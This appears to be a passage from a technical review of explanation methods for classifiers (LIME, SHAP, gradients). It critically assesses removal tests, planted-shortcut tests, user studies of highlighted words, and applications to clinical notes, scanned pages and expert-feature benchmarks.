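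Retraining also produces a new network at every stage, so the result describes a type of network on a task, and a user can't apply it directly to one particular classifier. The test takes too much computation to use with methods that need many queries per text, so the study includes neither LIME nor SHAP. Madsen and colleagues later avoided the retraining by training a single network to handle masked texts from the start, but they still rescored the remaining words after each round.

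### Planted shortcuts

Usually nobody knows which words a network relies on. Bastings and colleagues therefore chose a rule and trained networks to follow it. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, inserted them into copies of real texts, and labelled the copies according to the rule. In the simplest rule, one token means "positive" and another means "negative", while in a harder one, these tokens determine the label only if an additional token is present.

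Networks trained on the mixture of original and planted texts classified at least 99.7% of new planted texts correctly. Networks trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance. The successful networks must therefore have used the planted tokens. To measure an explanation method's precision, the method highlights as many words as there are planted tokens, and its precision is the share of planted tokens it finds.

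| Method and network | Film sentences, one token | Film sentences, token in context | Toxic comments, one token | Toxic comments, token in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length, BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradient length, LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Gradient times input, BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times input, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| LIME with 3,000 copies, BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
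| LIME with 3,000 copies, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The two gradient methods differ only in how they reduce each word's list of numbers to a single number, yet they nearly swap ranks between BERT and the LSTM. LIME nearly always found a single planted token. With BERT, its precision on the harder rule fell from 0.88 in film sentences to 0.59 in toxic comments, only slightly better than the 0.50 a method would score by always finding just one of the two tokens.

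Each number comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The planted tokens also always determine the label, while most real shortcuts are less reliable and compete with other evidence. Madsen and colleagues add that a network may behave quite differently on texts with and without a planted shortcut. The test is therefore most useful for checking whether a method would reveal a kind of shortcut that the user already suspects.

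The harder rule, which depends on more than one token, is realistic enough to be a useful test. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignored the rest of the text once it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The number 3 means nothing by itself, so this shortcut also depends on more than one token. A method that has only found single-token shortcuts might well miss it.

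### Networks with random weights

An explanation that describes what a network has learned should change when random weights replace the learned ones. Zafar and colleagues randomized the layers that classify the text and left the pretrained network beneath them unchanged. They then compared the top quarter of words in the explanations before and after, measuring overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists. Two random quarters would overlap by about 14%.

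KernelSHAP's explanations of a trained network overlapped on average by 29% with those of a randomised network, and by 65% with those of a network trained from a different random start. For simple gradients, the figures were 69% and 68%, so the gradients seem to depend mostly on the pretrained network and hardly at all on what the classifying layers learned. KernelSHAP did badly in one of the 16 cases, RoBERTa on whole film reviews, where the overlap was 85% with the randomised network and only 50% with the other trained one.

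Every method beat a random order in a removal test on the randomised networks, which Zafar and colleagues also count as a failure. That seems too harsh, because a network with random layers still responds more to some words than to others, and a faithful explanation should find those words. But the result shows that passing a removal test is no evidence that the classifier has learned anything sensible.

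Atanasova and colleagues randomised the whole network and measured agreement with human highlights. For simple gradients explaining an LSTM's predictions on film reviews, agreement was 0.106 with random weights and 0.108 after training, so training added almost nothing. Both figures were above the 0.079 for random scores. The LSTM classified film reviews poorly, so the explanation may have been accurate in showing no sensible reasons. On tweets, which the LSTM classified better, training raised agreement from 0.546 to 0.710.

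### Comparisons on newer language models

Tests on newer models haven't produced a stable ranking of explanation methods either. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested attention and gradients on seven open language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of words that each method ranked highest and compared them with 50 random sets of the same size. A method's win rate is the share of random sets that preserve less of the prediction than its top-ranked words do, so 50% is chance.

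With the other words deleted, attention had a higher win rate on e-SNLI than on film-review sentences for all seven models, averaging 73% and 57% respectively. Even if sentiment is easy, the rate could be lower on film reviews because a random fifth of a sentence may well contain an opinion word, which makes the random sets hard to beat. Gradients did worse than chance on film-review sentences for five of the seven models, and often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

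Basu and Chakraborty then replaced the other words with words from different texts, after filtering out those that indicate a label. For a Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, attention's win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement, while that of gradients stayed at about 83%, so the ranking of the two reversed. For a Qwen model, attention scored about 77% in both tests, and this agreement makes the result much better evidence. On whole film reviews, replacement gave Llama 3.2 a higher win rate than deletion did, at 91.8% against 71.3%.

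Win rates showed no correlation with agreement with human highlights on e-SNLI for the three models checked, though a weak correlation could not be ruled out.

Comparison with random sets can also reveal that a high comprehensiveness score is misleading. In a further test, Basu and Chakraborty applied both kinds of score to the steps of language models' written reasoning. The two scores led to different verdicts in 53 of 120 comparisons, and in 49 of these the raw score looked good although the explanation did not clearly beat random sets. One Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 on film-review sentences, but removing almost anything had a large effect, and its explanation beat only 20% of the random sets.

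*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests model-agnostic methods on 100 inputs, using a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. LIME and KernelSHAP did better than removing one word at a time and better than random scores, on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The paper also uses four models to compare KernelSHAP with a version fitted to log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds version was significantly better when the test measured changes in log-odds, but there was no detectable difference when it measured changes in probability.

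### Four levels of claim

The weakest claim a demonstration can support is that a method runs. One realistic input, the number of queries and a readable explanation are enough to show this. Watson and colleagues' two sentences from film reviews support this claim and little more.

Claiming that a method is faithful on a particular model requires comparing the method's predictions with that model's behaviour, so a test that trains new networks can't establish the claim. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions. The scores must predict, to within a stated margin, the effect of altering the input, and the model's training must have covered inputs altered in that way. Few ordinary classifiers meet the second condition. Basu and Chakraborty prefer to test the model as it is, and treat agreement between two ways of altering the text as a sign that the result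 is sound. This is weaker evidence, but an outsider can obtain it. The test should use a sample of ordinary inputs rather than a few good examples, and should include random sets of the same size and some alterations that the method didn't use to fit its explanation.

To claim that an explanation method is faithful on a task, a researcher needs to test it on several types of network, each trained more than once. On tweets, LIME did well for BERT and poorly for a convolutional network, so testing only one of them could have misled. Results also differ so much between headlines and film reviews that "sentiment" is too broad a name for a task. A researcher who has tested only film-review sentences should limit the claim to those.

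To show that a method generalises, researchers need to test it on tasks that lack the properties that make sentiment easy, preferably removing one property at a time. Toxic comments still contain telling words, but the effects of those words aren't additive. Sentence pairs are as short as film-review sentences, but their words depend on one another. Researchers should fix the method's settings in advance and report the worst results as well as the average. LIME comes closest to meeting this standard, with the best removal scores on six of the seven tasks in *ERASER*. But Atanasova and colleagues found it less faithful than simple gradients on both datasets that the two studies share.

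## What readers learn from highlighted words

Removal tests and planted shortcuts only compare an explanation with the classifier. Finding out whether a person learns anything from the explanation takes experiments with people, for which researchers mainly use two designs.

In a prediction test, participants study some of the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predict its output for other inputs. They have to predict its mistakes too, so a good score suggests that they have learned how it behaves. In a joint-accuracy test, participants do the classifier's task with its recommendation shown, and the researchers count their correct final answers.

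People working with a classifier can become more accurate without understanding it better. If the classifier is much more accurate than they are, anything that makes them accept more of its advice will improve their accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this accuracy gap in many earlier studies. In one study of deceptive reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the classifier's help, but the classifier alone was right 87.0% of the time.

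### Predicting outputs for tables and film reviews

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran prediction tests with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One classifier classified sentences from film reviews, and the other used a table of personal records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. They compared five explanation methods, including LIME and Anchors.

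In the first test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the second test, they predicted what the classifier would do with an altered version of an input, before and after seeing an explanation for the original. The classifier was wrong on half the inputs, so students couldn't succeed by giving the true label. They also had to answer every question, whereas the students who tested anchors for Ribeiro and colleagues could say "I don't know".

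Across both tests, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points on the tabular data (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20) and by 0.99 points on film reviews (about −9 to 11). None of the other four methods had a clear effect on either dataset when the two tests were combined.

Success on the table, arguably the easy case because its variables are obvious, did not predict success on text, though the evidence for a real difference is weak. The two intervals overlap, and by a rough calculation a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. With 39 tests spread over ten combinations of method and dataset, only about four people tried LIME on film reviews. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for part of the gain on the table.

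Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, but their ratings did not predict whether they would get the next answer right. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. Asking people whether an explanation is good may therefore reveal little about whether they learned from it.

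### Accepting wrong advice

Gagan Bansal (not the Mohit Bansal of the previous study) and colleagues measured joint accuracy. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging the sentiment of beer reviews, judging the sentiment of book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

The researchers chose questions on which people and the classifier were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. The classifier was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 LSAT questions. Everyone who received advice saw the classifier's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw LIME's highlights for the recommended class, or for both classes. For the LSAT, the researchers couldn't generate useful explanations automatically, so they wrote arguments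 of one or two sentences.

Recommendations helped people on all three tasks, but adding explanations gave no measurable further benefit. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% with highlights for the recommended class. The differences on book reviews and LSAT questions were not significant either.

On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the advice was right and lowered it when the advice was wrong, an effect the averages don't show. On book reviews, these explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the advice was wrong. Most of the classifier's mistakes there were easy for people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants therefore learned to distrust it.

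Results on the beer reviews followed the same pattern as those on the LSAT, both overall and for wrong advice, but the results for wrong advice differed between the beer and book reviews. The comparison with the LSAT needs caution because that task used written arguments instead of highlights. The results for wrong advice also come from only eight reviews in each set, so a few unusual reviews could have produced the difference between beer and books.

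In one condition, a researcher chose the highlighted phrases, and the display showed evidence for both classes when the classifier was unsure. More participants called these explanations useful than called LIME's useful in the same display (53% against 38% on beer reviews), but their decisions were not significantly better.

### Changing the output of a deception detector

Hotel reviews are a harder test than film reviews because people can hardly tell genuine ones from fake ones. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) recruited 173 online workers to study classifiers that can tell them apart. Participants first guessed whether the classifier would call a review genuine or fake. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing what the review said about the stay. They could see the classifier's output change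 as they typed.

Each person worked through 20 training reviews, with explanations for some groups, and 10 test reviews without any. These are the results for BERT, where a "flipped" review is one whose predicted class the participant managed to change:

| Help during training | Correct guesses | Test reviews flipped | Drop in confidence on test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
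| LIME highlights | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated Gradients highlights | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Highlights from a linear student | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same highlights and 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

No explanation clearly improved the guesses, and LIME and Integrated Gradients didn't help with editing the test reviews. Participants had paid attention to LIME, since 67% of the words they replaced first were among the fifth it highlighted most strongly, but those edits weren't very effective.

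The condition that helped used a different kind of explanation. The researchers collected about 13,700 more hotel reviews, recorded BERT's prediction for each, and trained a linear "student" model to imitate those predictions. The student agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the reviews. Participants saw the 20 words that counted most towards each class, along with highlights based on the student's weights. The highlights alone gave a smaller improvement that could be due to chance.

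Like LIME, this method is model-agnostic, but it describes BERT's behaviour over many reviews instead of explaining one prediction. It probably succeeded partly because a cue word can suggest what to add, while LIME can only highlight words that are already in the review. Nearly a fifth of the words that participants inserted during the test were cue words.

An explanation may also help only while it is visible. Another group studied a linear classifier with its coefficients shown as highlights, which is about as faithful as a word-level explanation can be. During training, they flipped the classifier's prediction on 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% without highlights. On the test reviews, where the highlights were no longer shown, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%.

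Arora and colleagues did not include an easier task for comparison. Hase and Bansal's result for LIME on film reviews would have correctly predicted that LIME wouldn't help in this study. A list of cue words did help, but neither of the sentiment studies gave readers one, so their results could not have predicted that.

### How the display changes the message

People can misread highlighted words even when the weights behind them are accurate. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 online workers 150 sentences each, with the words coloured at random. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colour was their only information about the word's importance, so nothing else should have affected their ratings.

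Participants rated short words as less important than long ones, and they rated words as more important if they were in short sentences or had strong sentiment. Long words cover a larger coloured area, which may explain the effect of word length. This effect disappeared when bar charts replaced the colours. Because of its strong sentiment, "dreary" may seem important to a reader of a film review whatever the explanation indicates.

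Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that the colouring of neighbouring words changes how important people think a word is, and that left and right neighbours have different effects. They question whether explanations should continue to show importance word by word.

A ranked list of the top five words always has five words, even if none of them matters much. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the classifier labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. LIME listed five words with weights below 0.04 and a constant of 0.91. Replacing three of the five words made the prediction negative, which readers could not have predicted from those weights.

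Longer lists are also harder to use. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment on house prices in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two variables but not one with eight. This is only indirect evidence about text, where readers at least know what the words mean.

In some languages, the chart labels can be illegible. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, tested the charts that SHAP and LIME produce for the right-to-left languages Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu. The attributions were correct, but Matplotlib, which draws the charts, put the letters in the wrong order. In the three languages that use Arabic script, it also failed to join the letters.

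Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language and had text-recognition software read them back. The error rate is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to recover the original word, divided by its length, so zero is perfect. A common workaround rearranges the letters before passing them to Matplotlib. Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, arranges them itself:

| Language | Default, version 3.10.8 | Workaround, version 3.10.8 | Default, version 3.11.0 | Workaround, version 3.11.0 |
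|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

The new version largely fixes the default charts. For anyone still using the workaround, however, it reverses the letters a second time without an error message. The remaining errors for Urdu come mostly from the recognition software, which does about as badly on well-drawn Urdu. Human readers may cope better than software in some cases, but Zia and Malik tested none. They describe the default Hebrew labels as readable, though backwards, despite an error rate of 0.842.

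### Written reasons in place of highlights

Language models can now write explanations in ordinary sentences. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 online participants to compare written explanations with highlighted words for reviews that might be fake. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanations much better), the average rating was 1.33 for satisfaction and 0.83 for mental effort. Some participants wanted both, and one asked for a short note beside each highlight saying why it was relevant.

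Written explanations can express things that highlights can't. For example, one explanation was that a reviewer had bought the same toy as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. Highlighting "daughter" and "son" would hardly convey the contradiction.

But the study doesn't show that the reasons were faithful, and the way they were produced gives reason to doubt it. The researchers interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews and put the cues they mentioned into a prompt. They used this prompt to have the language model make its own classification of the review and justify it with such cues. In a second prompt, they asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". Nothing in this procedure ties the reasons to how a separate classifier works.

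Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how people perceived the explanations. Ratings of the six qualities they asked about were also strongly correlated (0.99 between satisfaction and understandability), so the results mostly reflect one general preference. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, convincing written arguments for wrong LSAT answers lowered people's accuracy. Explanations could mislead people about fake reviews in the same way, but finding out would require a test that includes wrong predictions and records people's decisions.

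Naveed and colleagues chose fake reviews because genuine ones use much the same words. They accept that highlights work well for sentiment, but they didn't test this, and the results on beer and book reviews give it little support.

### What an expert might need

These results may be disappointing because the experiments tested the wrong people. A shopper wants to know whether to believe one prediction, while an engineer debugging a classifier wants to know what it responds to across many texts. The engineer can also query the classifier freely, and may learn most from an explanation that looks absurd. Naveed and colleagues write that attribution methods are valuable to experts but often fail everyday users. Bansal and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to experts such as doctors.

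Some cases support the reply. The word "Posting" in the newsgroup messages would mean little to most readers, but a developer learned from it what was wrong. Bansal and colleagues mention medical experts who noticed that a model treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of death from pneumonia, and so suspected a spurious correlation. However, that model was interpretable by design, and the experts saw a description of its overall behaviour, not an explanation of one prediction.

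There is little evidence that experts use model-agnostic explanations well. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists tended to misuse tools such as SHAP and rely on them too much. The business researchers whose papers Ragodos and colleagues examined also had professional training, but many still drew conclusions that their attributions couldn't support. Hase and Bansal's students had some technical background, but LIME did not measurably help them with film reviews.

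The editing task of Arora and colleagues is the closest to debugging, although their participants were not engineers. Its results suggest that a summary of a classifier's behaviour over thousands of texts may be more useful for finding its weaknesses than highlights on a single text. A direct test would be to plant a shortcut in a classifier and compare how often engineers find it with and without word weights, given the same number of queries.

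## Clinical notes, scanned pages and other expert material

Classifier decisions about hospital records and scanned business papers are harder to explain than those about film reviews. The documents are often long, few of their words determine the label on their own, and readers need training to tell a good reason from a bad one.

### Length of stay from discharge summaries

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) tried LIME on discharge summaries, the reports doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. They took 467 summaries of adults with kidney stones from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, and trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, to predict whether each patient had stayed longer than the median. The classifier read at most the first 1,024 tokens of each summary.

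They ran LIME on 20 summaries and deleted the ten highest-ranked words from each, one at a time. The classifier's confidence typically fell sharply after the first one or two deletions and changed little after the third or fourth. Deleting random words lowered it more gradually. These results partly support LIME, since its top words mattered more than random ones, but they also suggest that most words in a ten-word list contribute little. The evidence for this second point is weaker than it looks, because confidence may already have been too low to fall much further.

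Next they counted which words appeared most often in the 20 lists. The most common included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". After they filtered out such items, the remaining words included "pain", "blood", "ureteral" and "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder with a camera). They conclude that LIME often gives uninformative words high weights because of how often or where they appear.

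This conclusion relies on what seems plausible, because nobody checked whether the classifier ignores those words. "No" can reverse a medical finding, as in "no fever". MIMIC-IV replaces names, dates and other identifying details with underscores, so a summary with many underscores may describe a longer and more eventful stay. "Your" probably comes from the instructions to the patient, which are usually near the end, so it would fall within the first 1,024 tokens mainly in short summaries. These are guesses, but one could test the one about underscores by deleting every underscore and measuring how the predictions change. The count also favours common words such as "and", because a rarer word such as "cystoscopy" can be listed only for summaries that mention it.

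Miok and colleagues wrote an artificial note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease who arrives with chest pain. They used LIME to make 500 copies with words missing. The classifier gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability of a long stay above 0.75. One copy that scored 0.778 ends "presented with pain. Vitals. Labs: CK-. : for nitroglycerin." They consider this a fundamental flaw of methods that rely on perturbations.

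High confidence on a broken text does not by itself prove an explanation wrong. The copy that scored 0.778 still contains the patient's age, diabetes, a chronic disease and a heart drug, and a doctor might also expect a long stay from those details. Miok and colleagues don't report the score of the complete note. If it was, say, 0.95, then removing words lowered the probability, which is the kind of effect LIME is meant to measure.

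The explanation would mislead if the classifier treated words in fragments differently from the same words in complete notes. Showing this would require replacing words in fluent notes and comparing the changes in output with LIME's weights. The artificial note is also a poor test case because it is about chest pain and the classifier had trained only on kidney-stone patients, so the note was off-distribution before LIME removed any words.

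The study is therefore useful mainly as a list of things that can go wrong. It doesn't report the classifier's accuracy or compare clinical notes with easier texts such as film reviews, so it can't show that LIME does worse on the notes. Miok and colleagues list instability as one of LIME's problems but don't report running it repeatedly on the same note.

### How to cut up a scanned page

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) relied heavily on repeated runs in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*. They used RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as letters, memos and invoices. Their classifier was ResNet-50, an image network that receives the page as pixels, without a transcript. They explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three similar-looking categories that the network often confused.

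To explain an image classifier, LIME needs regions of the image to switch on and off. It usually gets them from Quickshift or SLIC, which group neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels. Both suit photographs, where an object often differs in colour from its surroundings. A scanned page is mostly dark marks on pale paper, so superpixels tend to cut through lines of text and join pieces of them to blank paper.

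Telnoff and colleagues compared superpixels with boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around each piece of text, with a plain grid, and with combinations of the two. LIME blacked out a random selection of regions in each copy, with an even chance for each region. They used four measures:

- Consistency is the average rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page. It is 1 if every run ranks the regions in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.
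- R-squared, as before, measures how well the surrogate fits the classifier's outputs.
- Insertion starts with every region blacked out and restores them from the most to the least important. A high score means that the probability recovers early.
- Deletion starts with the full page and blacks out the regions in the same order. A low score means that the probability falls early.

| Regions | Consistency | R-squared | Insertion | Deletion |
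|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and a 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

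Text boxes outperformed both kinds of superpixel on every measure. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that regions should follow the document's structure, and that choosing them is part of the explanation method rather than a neutral preparatory step.

The number of regions could explain much of the difference in consistency. As with sentences and words, fewer units give more stable rankings. The 4 × 4 grid, which does not depend on what is on the page, was the most consistent of all. Adding finer grids to the text boxes steadily lowered consistency, which was below SLIC's from 10 × 10 onwards. Telnoff and colleagues also found that consistency fell as the number of regions on a page rose. A fairer test would give SLIC as many regions as there are text boxes on the page.

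Text boxes beat the 4 × 4 grid on insertion and deletion, so having few regions doesn't fully explain their results. This comparison is the better evidence that making regions follow the text helps. (The grid's deletion score is 0.389 in the paper's text but 0.126 in its table.)

Adding one region for everything outside the text boxes lowered the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179. When the boxes are the only regions, the paper around them presumably stays visible in every copy. With the extra region, about half the copies show text on a black page, and the insertion test starts from an entirely black page instead of a pale one with dark boxes. The scores for different sets of regions thus partly measure how much the altered pages differ from the network's usual input. The set with the background region also had the highest R-squared in the table, so a surrogate can evidently fit well and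 still rank the regions badly. The fit may be high because blacking out the paper accounts for much of the variation by itself.

### The codes in the margin

The choice of regions matters most when a page contains a shortcut. The pages in RVL-CDIP come from about seven million documents made public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) found identification codes from the litigation on 92% of the pages. A classifier given only features of these codes was right 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing among 16 categories. When Larson and Leach removed the codes, a leading document classifier lost 11 percentage points of accuracy.

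Telnoff and colleagues tested on 60 pages whether LIME would reveal this shortcut. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first on 15 pages. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39, and on one page it was 71st, so few users would look far enough down the list to find it.

They blame SLIC's coarse regions, which merge the small code with the paper around it. But SLIC must have cut at least one page into 71 or more regions, so the problem is probably where the region boundaries fall. A region that holds half a code and some blank paper gets only part of the credit, while a text box usually holds the whole code and little else. Likewise, a sentence can contain a decisive word without isolating it.

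The comparison covers only the 15 pages where text boxes put the code first, so it can't show how often SLIC would have found a code that text boxes missed. Telnoff and colleagues also don't report covering the codes on those pages to see whether the prediction changed, which would have tested the explanation directly with one more query per page. The results come from one network and three categories, and other document classifiers also use the text and its position.

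Text boxes did well here because this shortcut consists of printed characters. If a network had learned to recognize invoices by punched holes in the left margin, text boxes alone would have no variable for the holes, and a grid or superpixels might reveal more.

### Comparing units with experts' features

The politeness task is one of six in the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, which scores automatic groupings in three fields. The cosmology tasks use maps of matter in the universe and records of changing light from supernovae and other objects. The psychology tasks concern politeness and emotion in short texts, and the medical tasks use chest X-rays and images from gallbladder surgery.

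A group is any set of pixels, words or moments in time. Let A(g) be the agreement of group g with the experts' features, from 0 to 1. If the input has d small parts, such as pixels, the score of a set of groups is

score = (1/d) Σᵢ (average of A(g) over the groups that contain part i),

where a part that belongs to no group counts as zero. Repeating a perfect group therefore can't raise the score, but adding a good group for a part of the input that had none does.

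A(g) is defined differently in each field. For the medical images, A(g) is the best overlap (pixels in both, divided by pixels in either) between the group and any marked structure, such as the liver or a lung. Cosmologists look for voids, which are large areas with little matter, and for dense clusters. A group on a matter map scores well if it consists almost entirely of one or the other. For the light records, a group scores well if the brightness at some wavelength follows a straight line and the observations have few gaps.

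These are the results for the five tasks other than politeness:

| Material | Whole input as one group | Random groups | Best automatic grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.465 | 0.108 | 0.364 (Segment Anything) |
| Chest X-rays | 0.215 | 0.043 | 0.342 (Quickshift) |
| Matter maps | 0.548 | 0.551 | 0.559 (Watershed) |
| Changing light | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.262 (clustering) |
| Emotion | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.118 (single words) |

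Segment Anything is a large network for segmenting images, and Watershed divides an image as if its brightness were a landscape filling with water. No segmentation method did best on every kind of image, so users can't rely on a single one for all of them. Quickshift, for example, gave the least consistent explanations on scanned pages but came closest to the anatomical structures in chest X-rays.

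On the surgery images, no automatic grouping scored as well as putting the whole image in one group, but this result reflects the scoring method as much as the groupings. Suppose the liver is the largest marked structure and fills 46 of an image's 100 pixels. A single group with all 100 pixels overlaps with the liver by 46/100, so every pixel scores 0.46. A program that outlined the liver perfectly but left everything else ungrouped would be far more useful to a surgeon, but it would also average 0.46, because it would score 1 on 46 pixels and 0 on the other 54.

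Some of the other scores are also hard to interpret. On the matter maps, random groups did about as well as the best program. Another program, not radiologists, outlined the structures in the chest X-rays, so that score measures how closely two programs agree. For emotion, the printed formula would give any single word about 0.76, so the 0.118 in the table must come from a different calculation.

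The score measures plausibility, meaning whether an expert would recognise the units, and doesn't depend on what a classifier responds to.

### Marking written explanations

Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), in *T-FIX*, apply a similar idea to explanations that language models write alongside their answers. They kept five of the six tasks and replaced chest X-rays with two others: predicting cardiac arrest from heart recordings, and predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from emergency-department records. For each task they drew up a list of criteria, such as that being over 65 makes sepsis more dangerous. A language model, usually GPT-5-mini, then marks each explanation as follows:

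1. Split the explanation into separate claims and merge any that repeat one another.
2. Reject claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help explain the answer. About 77% of claims pass.
3. For each criterion, collect the related claims and judge whether together they match it fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0).
4. Give each claim the best mark among its criteria, and average over all the claims, counting rejected ones as 0.

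If two of an explanation's five claims belong to full matches, one belongs to a partial match, one fits no criterion and one is invented, the explanation scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.5.

Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models available in January 2026, each with four styles of prompt. Scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.92 on emotion and from 0.64 to 0.90 on politeness, the two tasks closest to sentiment analysis. They were much lower on cardiac arrest (0.22 to 0.68) and sepsis (0.30 to 0.56). Asking the models to reason step by step or question themselves didn't consistently help. Models that answered more accurately didn't reliably score higher either. With 100 examples per task, the researchers had an 86% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

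The medical scores may be low partly because the marking is harder. Medical criteria often combine several symptoms, and Havaldar and colleagues had to revise the prompts further before the automatic marks agreed well with the doctors'. For the main check on the procedure's steps, doctoral students in machine learning who had been trained by experts reviewed 35 explanations. Experts in each field also reviewed 10 to 20 examples and mostly agreed with the marks.

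Another language model had drafted the criteria from published research, and the experts left about 90% of them unchanged. The draft may have been good, or the experts may have found it easier to accept a list than to think of what it left out.

T-FIX seems a reasonable test of whether an explanation uses the vocabulary and evidence of a profession, and it is easy to repeat on new explanations. But a language model can mention fever and a fast pulse because doctors do, and its explanation would get full marks on T-FIX whether or not those signs affected its answer.

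### What an explainer has to know about the data

Benchmarks of this kind can even penalise an explanation for revealing a shortcut. Suppose a model predicts sepsis partly from which monitor recorded the patient's pulse, because one hospital uses the newest monitors for its sickest patients. An explanation that mentioned the monitor would score lower, since the monitor fits none of the criteria. Jin and colleagues similarly exclude words such as "puppy" from their emotion features because the link with joy is spurious. Excluding them makes sense for describing emotion, but it would hide a classifier's reliance on "puppy", just as an expert's concepts would have hidden "Posting".

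Even when the variable is suitable, the user has to recognise what it reveals. An accountant who saw LIME highlight a number on an invoice might well take it for the invoice number and accept the explanation. To see the problem, the accountant would have to know that somebody added the number later, for a court case. This requires knowing how the collection was put together, which an expert on invoices may not know.

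The hospital study has a similar problem, which Miok and colleagues don't discuss. Doctors complete a discharge summary at the end of a stay, so it can mention events from the fifth day. A classifier could recognise a long stay from such remarks without learning anything useful at admission. A kidney specialist might find the highlighted words medically sensible and miss the problem.

Knowing about label errors and overlap between training and test data matters too. Larson and Leach reviewed all 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP and judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong, including 31.3% of those in the "letter" category. They also found that 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. A network may therefore recognise a particular page and respond to whatever makes it distinctive, such as a logo. A faithful explanation would then highlight the logo, and a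 reader who didn't know about the duplicates could wrongly conclude that the network associates logos with that category in general.

A suspected shortcut is fairly easy to test. The 69% accuracy from the identification codes alone shows that they predict the category in this collection, but not that any other classifier uses them. The loss of 11 points after their removal shows that a particular classifier does use them. That loss may understate how much the classifier relied on the codes, because it can use other evidence once they are gone.

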